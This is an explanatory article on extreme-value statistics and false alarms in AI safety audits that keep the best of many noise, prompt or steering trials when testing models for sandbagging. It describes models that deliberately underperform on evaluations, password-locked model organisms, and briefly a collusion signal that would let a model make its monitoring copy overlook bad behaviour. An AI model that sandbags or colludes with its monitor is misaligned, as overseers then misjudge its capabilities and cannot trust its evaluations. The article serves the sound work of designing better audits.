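# Extreme-value statistics and false alarms in AI safety tests that keep the best of many random trials

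## Tests that keep the best result of many random trials

Extreme-value statistics is the study of the largest and smallest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century or the best score in a long series of attempts. It matters for AI safety because some tests for hidden behaviour in AI models try many random changes, to the model or to its input, and keep only the most striking result. The largest of many chance results is large even when the model has no hidden behaviour. A tester who judges the best of 100 attempts by the standard for a single attempt will raise false alarms and overstate any real effects.

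One target of such tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Developers use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model that conceals such a capability could be deployed with too few safeguards. A model can also score below its ability without meaning to, for example because the prompt was poor or the grading program rejected the format of a correct answer. This is called under-elicitation. A model is honest on a task if it is not sandbagging there, so an honest model may still score well below its ability. Further training can often fix both problems at once, but the AI Security Institute, in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, wants to tell them apart because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

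A noise-injection test adds random numbers to a model's trained weights and checks whether any of the altered copies scores higher than the original. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed the test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that noise should only harm an honest model's performance, but may break whatever holds down a sandbagging model's performance.

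### One trial and a hundred trials

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model, which answers half the questions in a large question bank correctly, is deliberately underperforming. In each trial, the auditor puts a randomly chosen sentence before the prompt, draws 100 questions at random from the bank and counts the correct answers to get a score. If the model is not underperforming deliberately and the added sentence makes no difference, the score varies exactly as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin does. This is a null model, an exact description of how scores would vary if the effect being tested for were absent.

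The p-value of a score is the probability, under the null model, of a score at least that high. It is about 7% for a score of 58 and about 0.2% for a score of 65. If the auditor decides in advance to flag the model at 62 or more, the detector will flag an honest model in about 1% of trials, which is its false alarm rate. Power is the probability that the detector flags a model with the hidden property, at a stated false alarm rate. If the extra sentence released a hidden ability and raised accuracy to 65%, the score would reach 62 about 77% of the time, so the power would be about 77%. If it raised accuracy only to 55%, the power would be about 10%.

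Now let the auditor try 100 different sentences on the honest model, with new questions each time. A single trial passes without an alarm with probability 0.99. All 100 pass without one with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 37%. So at least one alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For any false alarm rate *a* per trial and any number *N* of independent trials, the probability of at least one false alarm is

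1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*

If *a* is 1%, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 10% with ten trials, about 50% with 69, and nearly 100% with 1,000. The formula holds only if the trials are independent. If the auditor used the same 100 questions every time, the scores would tend to rise and fall together, and the probability would usually be lower. If all the trials always gave the same result, the probability would be 1%.

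An auditor who reports only the highest of the 100 scores is using a max statistic. The model, the questions and the cut-off of 62 are unchanged, but the false alarm rate is now 63%. The p-values also change meaning. A score of 65 is surprising in one planned trial, but an honest model will reach it at least once in about one in six audits of 100 trials. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including that nobody chose the result for its size, an assumption that keeping the best trial violates.

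A p-value is also not the probability that the null model is true, a misreading that Greenland and colleagues list first among 25. Imagine 1,000 models, of which ten are sandbagging (the real proportion is unknown). One trial per model, with a 1% false alarm rate and 77% power, would flag about eight of the sandbaggers and ten of the honest models, so more than half of the alarms would be false. With 100 trials per model and the same cut-off, the auditor would flag about 630 honest models. Even if the detector caught all ten sandbaggers, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

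### Where best-of-many results arise

Noise tests involve many trials, because the tester draws many noise vectors and may apply each at several strengths. Fabien Roger's post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025) describes a typical case. Roger used a model that had been trained in an earlier experiment to do badly at mathematics unless a password appeared. He added noise to its internal activations and tested it on 32 problems. In the only setting where noise helped, the best of 100 noise vectors produced a small gain. With so few problems and so many vectors, a small gain from the best one is hard to distinguish from luck.

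Random trials can also come from varying the prompt. Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which one team built five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team tried to find the sandbaggers. The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of them Bible verses, and looked for surprising rises in score. Trying sixteen prompts on each of the game's 21 pairings of model and task would make 336 comparisons, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce three or four alarms by chance on average. The team also struggled to repeat the runs often enough to be confident in any single rise.

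Tests that alter a model's internal state can also keep the best of many trials. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at any layer a researcher can push the internal state in a chosen direction, called a steering direction. Trying many directions at every layer soon adds up to thousands of trials. Security testers who repeat an attack until it works also report a maximum, though a single success may be exactly what they are looking for.

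Developers can also test many whole models and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. The arithmetic is the same as in tests for hidden behaviour, so the best of 27 scores will tend to overstate the quality of the variant that earned it.

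### Three claims that a striking maximum invites

Suppose the auditor's best trial scored 66, against 50 for the unchanged model. It is easy to slide from one to the next of these claims:

1. This trial scored higher.
2. The changed model is better, and would score higher again.
3. The original model was hiding the ability.

The changed model scored higher in the trial, but it may not do better on new questions, because the lead may be due to chance. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this kind of selection can inflate a score. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best-scoring version whenever it beat the current one. They then compared the score used for selection with accuracy on 600 other questions. When the loop used 16 questions to choose, the final score was too high by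 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it was too high by 1 to 5 points. The loops selected repeatedly on the same questions, so a single best-of-four choice would probably inflate the score less. Still, a 16-point lead on a short test can be mostly luck. The auditor can check by testing the winning change again on questions that played no part in choosing it.

Even if the altered model really is better, that does not show that the original was hiding anything, because random changes can improve an honest model too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) selected the best of many randomly altered copies of a model and combined their answers by majority vote. This raised the scores of OLMo3-7B Base, whose public training data and methods let them rule out intentional sandbagging. In another model, much of the gain on school mathematics came from putting correct answers into the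 format that the grading program expected. Random changes can fix this kind of under-elicitation, just as they can disrupt sandbagging.

Testing both models on a thousand fresh questions would establish that the altered copy is better, but the auditor still would not know why the original was worse. Finding out requires a different kind of evidence, such as how much the same treatment improves models known to be honest.

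Both steps caused trouble in the game Taylor and colleagues ran. In its first phase the searchers relied mostly on prompting and classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models. One of these was a copy of a small public model with idle layers added to make it look bigger, and it gained more from the prompts than one of the two sandbaggers did. The searchers rightly suspected the other sandbagger on a hacking task, after a prompt raised its score by 8 points. But rises of that size were also common among the honest models, and the searchers never found a principled way to tell which ones were suspicious. Some of the rises may have been luck and others real improvements, but with so few repeats it was hard to tell which.

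Later in the game, the searchers could also train the models, and they again mistook an innocent gain for sandbagging. Training one honest model on a single correct answer raised its score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, and the searchers continued to believe it was sandbagging on those questions.

### Why testers use the maximum anyway

Averaging over all the trials may obscure a real recovery of ability, even if it looks safer given these hazards, because only a few of the random changes may affect the mechanism that hides the ability. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three open models that they had made to sandbag in four different ways. In their account, the intention to underperform lies along a single direction in the model's internal state. Resetting the component along that direction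 to its honest value at a single layer should restore the full ability, but only if the layer comes after the early ones that set the signal and before the later one that fixes the answer. If a tester knows neither the direction nor the right layers, most random changes would presumably fail to restore the ability.

If one of the auditor's 100 sentences unlocks the model and raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%, while the other 99 do nothing, the average score rises only from 50 to 50.3. Chance alone moves an average over 10,000 answers by about half a point, so a test on the average with a 1% false alarm rate would catch this model about 4% of the time. A test on the maximum needs a stricter cut-off than a test on a single trial, 69 instead of 62, to keep the false alarm rate for all 100 trials together just under 1%. The unlocked trial would reach 69 more than 99% of the time. If most of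 the other changes lowered accuracy, as random noise in a model's weights may well do, the average could even fall while a test on the maximum still caught the model.

The average becomes the better statistic when the effect is small and widespread. If every one of the 100 sentences raised accuracy by two points, the test on the average would catch the model about 95% of the time and the test on the maximum about 4%. The case for the maximum therefore depends on the belief that few changes break the hiding and that those few break it thoroughly. That belief is plausible for sandbagging, but the tester should settle on it before seeing the scores, because computing both statistics and reporting the more impressive one would be a further selection.

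Rare successes are most useful when a tester can check them. Roger gives the example of a collusion signal, a secret sign that a model might use to make a monitoring copy of itself overlook bad behaviour. If noise made the model reveal the right signal once in 10,000 attempts, that would still be far better than guessing, because a tester could try each candidate on the monitoring copy to see if it works. An auditor can't check a score of 66 on a 100-question test this way. To judge it, the auditor has to know how high the best of 100 honest scores would normally be.

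## How the largest of many chance results behaves

The auditor's best trial scored 66 out of 100, on a model that normally answers half the questions correctly. To see how surprising that is, suppose the auditor runs the unchanged model 100 times without the added sentences, each time on 100 questions drawn afresh from the bank, so that the runs differ only by luck. The best run will still score between 62 and 63 on average, and it will reach 66 in about one in twelve such audits.

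### The distribution of the maximum

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a single score is at most *x*. The largest of *N* scores is at most *x* only if every one of them is. If the scores are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(maximum ≤ *x*) = *F*(*x*)^*N*

If one run has chance *a* of reaching a given score, the maximum of *N* runs reaches it with chance 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*, the same expression that gave the chance of at least one false alarm. This formula is exact for any number of runs and any distribution of scores. For the unchanged model, whose scores vary like coin tosses, *a* comes from the binomial distribution.

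| Score | Chance that one run reaches it | Chance that the best of 100 runs reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 62 | 1.05% | 65% |
| 64 | 0.33% | 28% |
| 66 | 0.09% | 8.6% |
| 68 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 70 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

The lowest cut-off that keeps the false alarm rate for the whole audit below 5% is 67.

The maximum also varies less than a single score. The standard deviation is 5 points for single scores and about 2 for the best of 100, which falls between 60 and 66 in nine audits out of ten. If two auditors each run 100 trials on the same honest model, both will probably report a best score in the low sixties, and they may mistake this agreement for a successful replication.

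### How fast the maximum grows

Scores on 100 questions follow the normal distribution closely when accuracy is near 50%, so it helps to know the expected maximum of *N* independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Call it *m*(*N*). It has no simple formula, but a computer can evaluate it as

*m*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*. A University of Washington table gives 1.539 for ten variables. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, provides a few lines of code for the expected gap between the largest and smallest of *N* values, which is twice *m*(*N*). For 100 values the gap is 5.015, so *m*(100) is 2.51.

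Many textbooks use the approximation √(2 ln *N*) instead. It comes from finding the height *b* that one value in *N* would exceed. The normal tail beyond *b* is roughly e^(−*b*²/2) divided by 2.5*b*. Ignoring the divisor and setting the rest equal to 1/*N* gives *b* = √(2 ln *N*). But the divisor matters unless *N* is enormous, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the unchanged model's expected best score, calculated from the exact binomial distribution.

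| Trials | Expected maximum | √(2 ln *N*) | Overshoot | Expected best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% | 57.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% | 62.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 | 16% | 65.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% | 66.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% | 73.8 |

An auditor who relied on the approximation would expect the best of 100 honest runs to score about 65, nearly three points too high, and might dismiss a real effect as luck. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) describes a simulation in which the approximation also led to real effects being missed. The simulation hid 60 weak signals among 10,000 measurements. Keeping every measurement above √(2 ln *N*) found about six of the signals on average. More accurate cut-offs found up to 14, though with somewhat looser control of false discoveries.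 The paper recommends dropping the approximation unless *N* is "fantastically large".

Their replacement is the value that a single normal draw exceeds with probability 0.561/*N*, which any spreadsheet can compute. For 500 trials it gives 3.06, and the true value is 3.04. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that needs only logarithms, (0.2069 ln ln *N* + 0.942)^4. For 100 trials it gives 2.50.

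### More questions or fewer trials

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of trials but in direct proportion to the noise in each score. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 1,000 raises the expected best score by less than four points. If the scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the best score among *N* equally good candidates exceeds their true value by σ × *m*(*N*) on average. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the same rule for auctions, where the highest of several noisy bids tends to be an overestimate.

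For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* random questions, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The best of *N* runs therefore exceeds the model's true accuracy by about

*m*(*N*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 runs of 100 questions, the excess is 12.5 points. Asking 400 questions per run halves it to about 6. To halve it by reducing the number of runs instead, the auditor would have to cut them from 100 to about six, and would then probably miss an effect that only a few changes produce.

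The same trade-off appears when the auditor can collect only a fixed number of answers, say 10,000. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the best score from ten runs of 1,000 questions will average about 2.4 percentage points above its true accuracy, while a thousand runs of ten questions will produce at least one perfect score 62% of the time.

The square-root rule for questions holds even when the models' scores are not independent. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) studied equally good models that all answer the same questions. They showed that, in a long test of *n* questions, luck inflates the winner's accuracy by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, however similar the models' answers are. Greater similarity reduces this excess by the same proportion whatever the length of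 the test. If the models differ in quality, the excess is smaller still, because fewer of them have a realistic chance of scoring highest.

### Three limiting shapes

Averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, whatever the quantities are, provided their variance is finite. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the corresponding result for maxima. Take *N* independent values from one distribution, subtract a centre *b*(*N*) from their maximum and divide by a scale *a*(*N*), so that the result neither drifts nor spreads as *N* grows. The rescaled maximum need not settle down to any distribution. But if it does, and the limit is not just a single fixed value, then up to a change of centre and scale the limit must have one of three forms:

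- Gumbel: exp(−e^(−*x*)). This is the limit for the normal and exponential distributions, and for others whose tails thin out at a comparable rate.
- Fréchet: exp(−*x*^(−α)) for positive *x*. It arises when the tail falls only as a power of *x*, so that the largest value can dwarf all the others. Ratios whose denominators can come close to zero often have such tails.
- Weibull: exp(−(−*x*)^α) for negative *x*. It arises for some quantities with a finite upper limit, such as a random number between 0 and 1.

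The generalized extreme-value distribution combines the Fréchet, Weibull and Gumbel distributions in a single formula. *Space-time modelling of extreme events* (2012) gives it as exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − η)/τ]^(−1/ξ)}, where η sets the location and τ the scale. The shape parameter ξ is positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull. Gumbel is the limit as ξ approaches zero.

For standard normal scores, the usual scale is 1/√(2 ln *N*) and the usual centre is

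*b*(*N*) = √(2 ln *N*) − (ln ln *N* + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln *N*))

For 100 scores, the centre is 2.37 and the scale is 0.33. A standard Gumbel variable has mean 0.577, so the predicted average maximum is 2.37 + 0.577 × 0.33, or 2.56. This is much closer to the true average of 2.51 than √(2 ln *N*) is. On the auditor's test, the predicted average is 62.8 points, compared with a true average of 62.5.

The Gumbel approximation is much worse far out in the tail, where a tester sets cut-offs. It puts the chance that the best of 100 runs reaches 66 at 10.2%, when the true figure is 8.6%. For 69 it gives 1.7%, nearly twice the true 0.9%, and for 72 it gives more than four times the true value.

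The approximation improves only slowly as the number of trials grows. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, who first worked out the three limits in 1928, noted the "extreme slowness" of the normal case. In 1979 Peter Hall proved that the largest error in the approximated probabilities shrinks no faster than 1/ln *N*, whatever centre and scale one chooses. To halve an error of that order, a tester has to double ln *N*, which means squaring the number of trials, from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) showed that the error shrinks even more slowly with the usual constants above, behaving like (ln ln *N*)²/(16e ln *N*), where e is about 2.718.

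Convergence is slow because the normal tail falls faster than an exponential one. The Gumbel form approximates the tail above the centre as exponential, shrinking by the same fraction with each equal step. At *x* scale units above the centre, the normal tail is roughly e^(−*x*²/(4 ln *N*)) times the exponential value, and this factor approaches 1 only as ln *N* becomes large.

Better constants reduce the error but don't change the rate at which it shrinks as *N* grows. In *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013) centred the maximum on the level that each value has a 1 in *N* chance of exceeding. For 1,000 values, this cut the largest error in any probability from about 5 percentage points with the constants Hall used to 1.5.

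A tester who knows the distribution of a single score can compute *F*(*x*)^*N* in one line of code and does not need the Gumbel form. The shortcut exp(−*N* × *a*), where *a* is the chance that one score exceeds *x*, is also very accurate. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) separates the errors for normal scores and finds that this shortcut contributes only about ln(*N*)/*N*. Nearly all the error comes from then replacing the normal tail with an exponential one.

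### Scores above a high threshold

The limit theorem uses only the single largest value from each batch of trials, which wastes data. A companion result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, describes every value above a high threshold. If the maxima have one of the three limits, the amount *y* by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution, whose cumulative probability is

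*H*(*y*) = 1 − (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ is a scale that depends on the threshold, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite point. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−*y*/σ), so each further point of excess cuts the probability of a still larger excess by the same fraction. Analysts fit this distribution to estimate p-values too small to simulate directly and to forecast rare behaviour from a limited number of trials.

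The auditor's test shows how such a fit can go wrong. The chance that one run reaches 63 is 57% of the chance that it reaches 62. If that ratio held at every step, a run would reach 70 about 12 times in 100,000. The true figure is four in 100,000, because the ratio falls steadily, to 43% by the step from 69 to 70. A negative ξ would account for some of this decline, but the tester would have to estimate ξ from the few scores above the threshold.

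### Why exact counting suits test scores

The limit theorem does not strictly apply to test scores, because they are whole numbers of correct answers and cannot exceed the number of questions. If a model has any chance of a perfect score, enough runs will eventually produce one, and further runs cannot improve on it. No choice of centre and scale then turns the distribution of the best score into a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution. With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, a perfect score would take around 2^100 runs, so the cap has no practical effect. A perfect score on ten questions would take only about 1,000 runs at the same accuracy. For the best of 1,000 ten-question runs, the normal formula gives an average of 101%, while the exact average is 96%.

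Accuracy far from 50% causes trouble even on longer tests, because the binomial distribution becomes lopsided. Consider three models, each run 100 times on 100 fresh questions:

| True accuracy | Expected best score, normal formula | Expected best score, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 18.2 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 97.5 | 96.7 |

These small differences matter more for cut-offs. For the model at 10%, the normal formula gives about a 7% chance that the best run reaches 20, but the true chance is 18%. For the model at 90%, it gives a 46% chance that the best run reaches 98, but the true chance is again 18%. The normal formula therefore understates false alarms for weak models and overstates them for strong ones. Models suspected of sandbagging will often have low scores, and at low scores the error makes chance results look more significant than they are.

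To calculate the cut-off exactly, the tester computes the binomial chance *a* that one run reaches each possible score, converts it to 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*, and picks the lowest score for which the result is below the chosen false alarm rate. Because scores are whole numbers, the achieved rate will usually be somewhat below the target. In the running example, a cut-off of 66 gives a rate of 8.6% and a cut-off of 67 gives 4.3%, and the auditor cannot get a rate in between.

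Using the binomial distribution assumes that the auditor knows the model's accuracy, draws the questions independently from a large bank and draws new ones for every run. Real tests often break the last assumption, because reusing one set of questions for every trial takes less work.

### Trials that share questions

Suppose the model answers the easy half of the question bank correctly 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 50%. If the auditor draws 100 questions once and uses them for all 100 runs, the scores are correlated, because a draw with many easy questions raises every score. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in a single score that comes from the draw of questions. For one answer, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance of the success rate across questions is 0.16, so ρ is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

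When every pair of scores has the same correlation, the effect on the maximum is easy to derive. Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, write each standardized normal score as the sum of a shared part and a private part:

*X*(*i*) = √ρ × *Z*(0) + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*(*i*)

The *Z*s are independent standard normal variables, and *Z*(0) is the same in every trial. Since the shared part moves all the scores equally, it cannot affect which one wins. The maximum is therefore

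√ρ × *Z*(0) + √(1 − ρ) × (largest of the *Z*(*i*))

The shared part averages to zero, so the expected maximum is √(1 − ρ) × *m*(*N*). With ρ at 0.64, this is 60% of its value for independent trials, and the expected best score falls from 62.5 to 57.5. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, ρ is 1 and running it 100 times gives the same score as running it once.

The upper tail of the best score shrinks less than its average, because the shared part adds its own variation. The standard deviation of the best score rises from about 2 points to about 4. For independent normal scores, the cut-off must be 3.28 standard deviations above the mean to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. With ρ at 0.64, the cut-off falls only to 2.89, even though the average maximum drops by 40%.

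The variation that correlated trials share can eventually dominate the behavior of their maximum. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) gives the example of the largest of many sample correlations between equally correlated variables. The limiting distribution of this maximum can be Gumbel, normal or a mixture of the two, depending on how strong the common correlation is relative to the number of variables. A tester who fits a Gumbel curve to the maxima of correlated trials may therefore have the wrong shape as well as the wrong constants.

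The auditor can estimate ρ from the scores, because a shared component makes them cluster. Hiltunen and Rho estimate it by subtracting the variance among the standardized scores from 1. A single score on fresh questions has variance 25, in squared points, so if the variance among the 100 runs is about 9, the estimate is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64. In Hiltunen and Rho's simulations, 20 scores were enough for reasonable control of the false alarm rate. The method assumes that every pair of trials is equally correlated, which is plausible for repeated runs of an unchanged model but less plausible for trials that change the model in related ways.

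### The baseline that every trial shares

Testers usually report how far the best trial beat the unchanged model, so they have to measure the unchanged model too. Suppose the auditor runs it once on 100 questions as a baseline, then subtracts that score from the score of each of 100 other runs on fresh questions. Each difference has twice the variance of a single score, and any two differences have a correlation of one half because they share the same baseline. The larger variance raises the expected lead of the best run, and the correlation lowers it by the same factor, so the expected lead is again 12.5 points (√2 × 5 × √½ × 2.51).

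But an unlucky baseline makes every trial look good, so the best score's lead over the baseline varies far more than the best score itself. If the auditor knows that the true accuracy is 50%, the best score exceeds it by 16 points or more in 8.6% of audits of an honest model. The rate rises to 29% if the auditor measures the lead against one baseline run instead. The auditor can reduce this problem by using many more answers for the baseline than for any single trial. With 10,000 answers, the baseline's standard deviation drops to half a point and the problem almost disappears. Using the same questions for the baseline and the trials also helps, because chance differences in question difficulty then cancel.

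Physicists have found the same structure in searches that test every part of a range against one reference sample. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports that sharing the sample makes the results correlated, with the same correlation between every pair.

### The effective number of trials

It is tempting to summarize dependence with one figure, the number of independent trials whose maximum would behave like that of the correlated trials actually run. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on...*, define it for studies that test hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for links with a disease. If α is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, and *a* is the probability for each test alone, the effective number is

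ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − *a*)

For independent tests, the effective number equals the actual number. For the auditor's 100 runs on shared questions, with ρ at 0.64, it is about 27 when the overall false alarm rate is 5% and about 55 when the rate is 0.1%. Runs with a shared component often reach a moderately high score together but seldom an extreme one, so they behave more like independent runs at stricter cut-offs. Matching the average maximum instead of the tail would give an effective number of only about nine.

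The effective number of trials therefore means little without the false alarm rate it was calculated for. An analysis of gamma-ray data, *An All-Sky Search for Bursts of Very High Energy Gamma Rays* (2018), also found that this number depends on the single-trial probability, and noted that the number of trials actually run is a safe upper limit. Halle and colleagues tested popular shortcuts that calculate one effective number from the correlations between genetic markers, without considering the test's cut-off. These shortcuts generally did not keep the overall error rate at its stated level.

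The effective number of trials for an average differs from the one for a maximum, and confusing them can cause large errors. *N* scores with pairwise correlation ρ carry as much information about their common mean as *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent scores. In Arbuzov's example, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. *Phantom Evidence (2026)* points out that this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand trials are worth no more than ten independent ones. The auditor's 100 runs are worth 1.6 independent runs for estimating the model's average accuracy. An auditor who corrected the maximum using 1.6 instead of the right figure, 27, would raise far too many false alarms.

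### Sweeps and the look-elsewhere effect

Trials are also dependent when a noise test applies one noise vector at gradually increasing strengths. At strengths of 0.0100 and 0.0101, the altered models are almost identical, so their scores on the same questions will nearly match. Treating 1,000 such strengths as independent trials would greatly overstate the role of chance, but treating them as one trial would ignore the tester's search of the whole range.

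Particle physicists face this problem when they look for a new particle of unknown mass. The particle would appear as a bump somewhere in a smooth graph, but random fluctuations produce bumps too. Physicists call the resulting inflation of significance the look-elsewhere effect. They could estimate it by simulating the whole search many times with no particle present. But their standard for a discovery is five standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 3.5 million, and estimating such a small probability directly would take around ten million simulations. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, used earlier work by the statistician Robert Davies to estimate it with about a hundred.

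The method treats the test statistic as a curve across the search range and counts upcrossings, the places where the curve rises through a chosen level. The curve's maximum can exceed a high level *c* only if the curve starts above *c* or crosses it upwards at least once. The chance of at least one upcrossing is at most the average number of upcrossings. Adding that average to the chance of starting above *c* therefore gives an upper limit on the chance that the maximum exceeds *c*. This limit becomes accurate when *c* is high and upcrossings are rare.

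High upcrossings are too rare to count in a small simulation, but low ones are plentiful, and theory gives the ratio between them. For a smooth curve that has a standard normal distribution at every point, the result is

P(maximum > *c*) ≤ P(one point > *c*) + *U* × e^(−(*c*² − *u*²)/2)

where *U* is the average number of upcrossings at a low level *u*. Suppose that, when nothing but chance is at work, the auditor's curve rises through its own mean four times on average as the noise strength increases. Then *u* is 0 and *U* is 4. The chance that the curve exceeds three standard deviations somewhere is at most 0.13% + 4 × 1.11%, or about 4.6%. That is what 35 independent trials would give. At four standard deviations the equivalent number is 43. Neither figure changes if the auditor tests 2,000 strengths along the curve instead of 200, since a finer grid only traces the same curve more closely.

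Gross and Vitells tested their method on a simulated search for a bump on a smooth background. In 100 simulations they counted an average of 4.34 upcrossings at a low level, which corresponded to 5.58 effectively independent regions. The predicted tail probabilities agreed closely with about a million full simulations. They also showed that the trial factor, the ratio of the corrected p-value to the uncorrected one, grows in proportion to the significance of the bump. With 5.58 regions it is about 22 at three standard deviations and 36 at five. It grows because the search also finds the best position within each region, and this matters more for higher peaks. *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022) shows that when the covariance between points on the curve is known, a formula gives the average number of upcrossings without even the small set of simulations.

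A well-known application is the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson. In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) report that the ATLAS experiment found an excess of 5.9 standard deviations at one mass. Correcting for the full range of masses searched, with a trial factor of about 100, reduced the excess to 5.1. They stress that the trial factor depends on the range searched divided by the width of the bump the analysis looks for. In a noise test, the corresponding width is how far the noise strength must change for the score to become effectively independent of its earlier value.

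The formula can be applied to noise tests only with care. A score out of 100 changes in jumps rather than smoothly. If the model samples its answers at random, scores at neighbouring noise strengths also differ because of sampling noise, so a finer grid adds upcrossings without limit. Stronger noise will usually lower an honest model's accuracy too, which violates the formula's assumption of a constant mean. When these departures are large, simulating the whole sweep is safer, and for a false alarm rate of 1% or 5% this takes thousands of simulations at most.

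No formula can settle how much of the search to count. Grosso and colleagues note that a student may correct for one graph, the head of a research programme for all its analyses, and the director of a laboratory for every experiment there. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. About three of these would exceed four standard deviations by chance, which helped explain why so many reported particles had failed to reappear. Such bumps easily fooled experts. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

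Grosso and colleagues ask analysts to state which search a corrected p-value covers. In a noise test, the choice can reverse the conclusion. An auditor who sweeps one noise vector through all its strengths and sees a peak of three standard deviations can report a p-value of about 4.6% for that sweep. But if that vector was the best of 100, each swept the same way with independent results, an honest model would produce a peak at least that high about 99% of the time.

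## Why the selected result overstates the true effect

An auditor who keeps the best of many trials can raise a false alarm by reporting an effect when none of the changes did anything, or can find a change that works but overstate its effect. Guarding against false alarms does not prevent overstatement and can make it worse.

Suppose one of the auditor's 100 sentences raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 55%, and the other 99 have no effect. The auditor flags the model only if some trial scores at least 67 out of 100, which keeps the false alarm rate for the whole audit below 5%. The helpful sentence reaches 67 about 1% of the time. When it does, its score averages about 68, so the auditor reports a gain of 18 points when the true gain is five. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but exaggerate the reported gain further, because the sentence would need more luck to reach it.

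### The winner's curse

A result selected for being the largest tends to overstate its own true value. This is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, such as those in which oil companies bid for drilling rights. In Arbuzov's extreme example, one of ten bidders knows the exact value and wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A trial scored on many questions is at a similar disadvantage against trials scored on few, because scores from fewer questions are noisier and spread further in both directions.

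Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. In a 2007 correction, they replaced some miscalculated figures but confirmed that the shortfall shrinks when the options' true values are further apart.

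### How much of the winner's lead is noise

The size of the overstatement depends on how much the trials really differ. Let their true effects have variance *s*², and let measurement add independent noise with variance *e*². The measured effects then have variance *s*² + *e*². If both parts follow normal distributions, trials that measure *d* points above the average trial have a true lead of

*d* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

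on average. The fraction is the covariance between true and measured effects, *s*², divided by the variance of the measured effects. The rest of the lead, a share of *e*²/(*s*² + *e*²), is noise.

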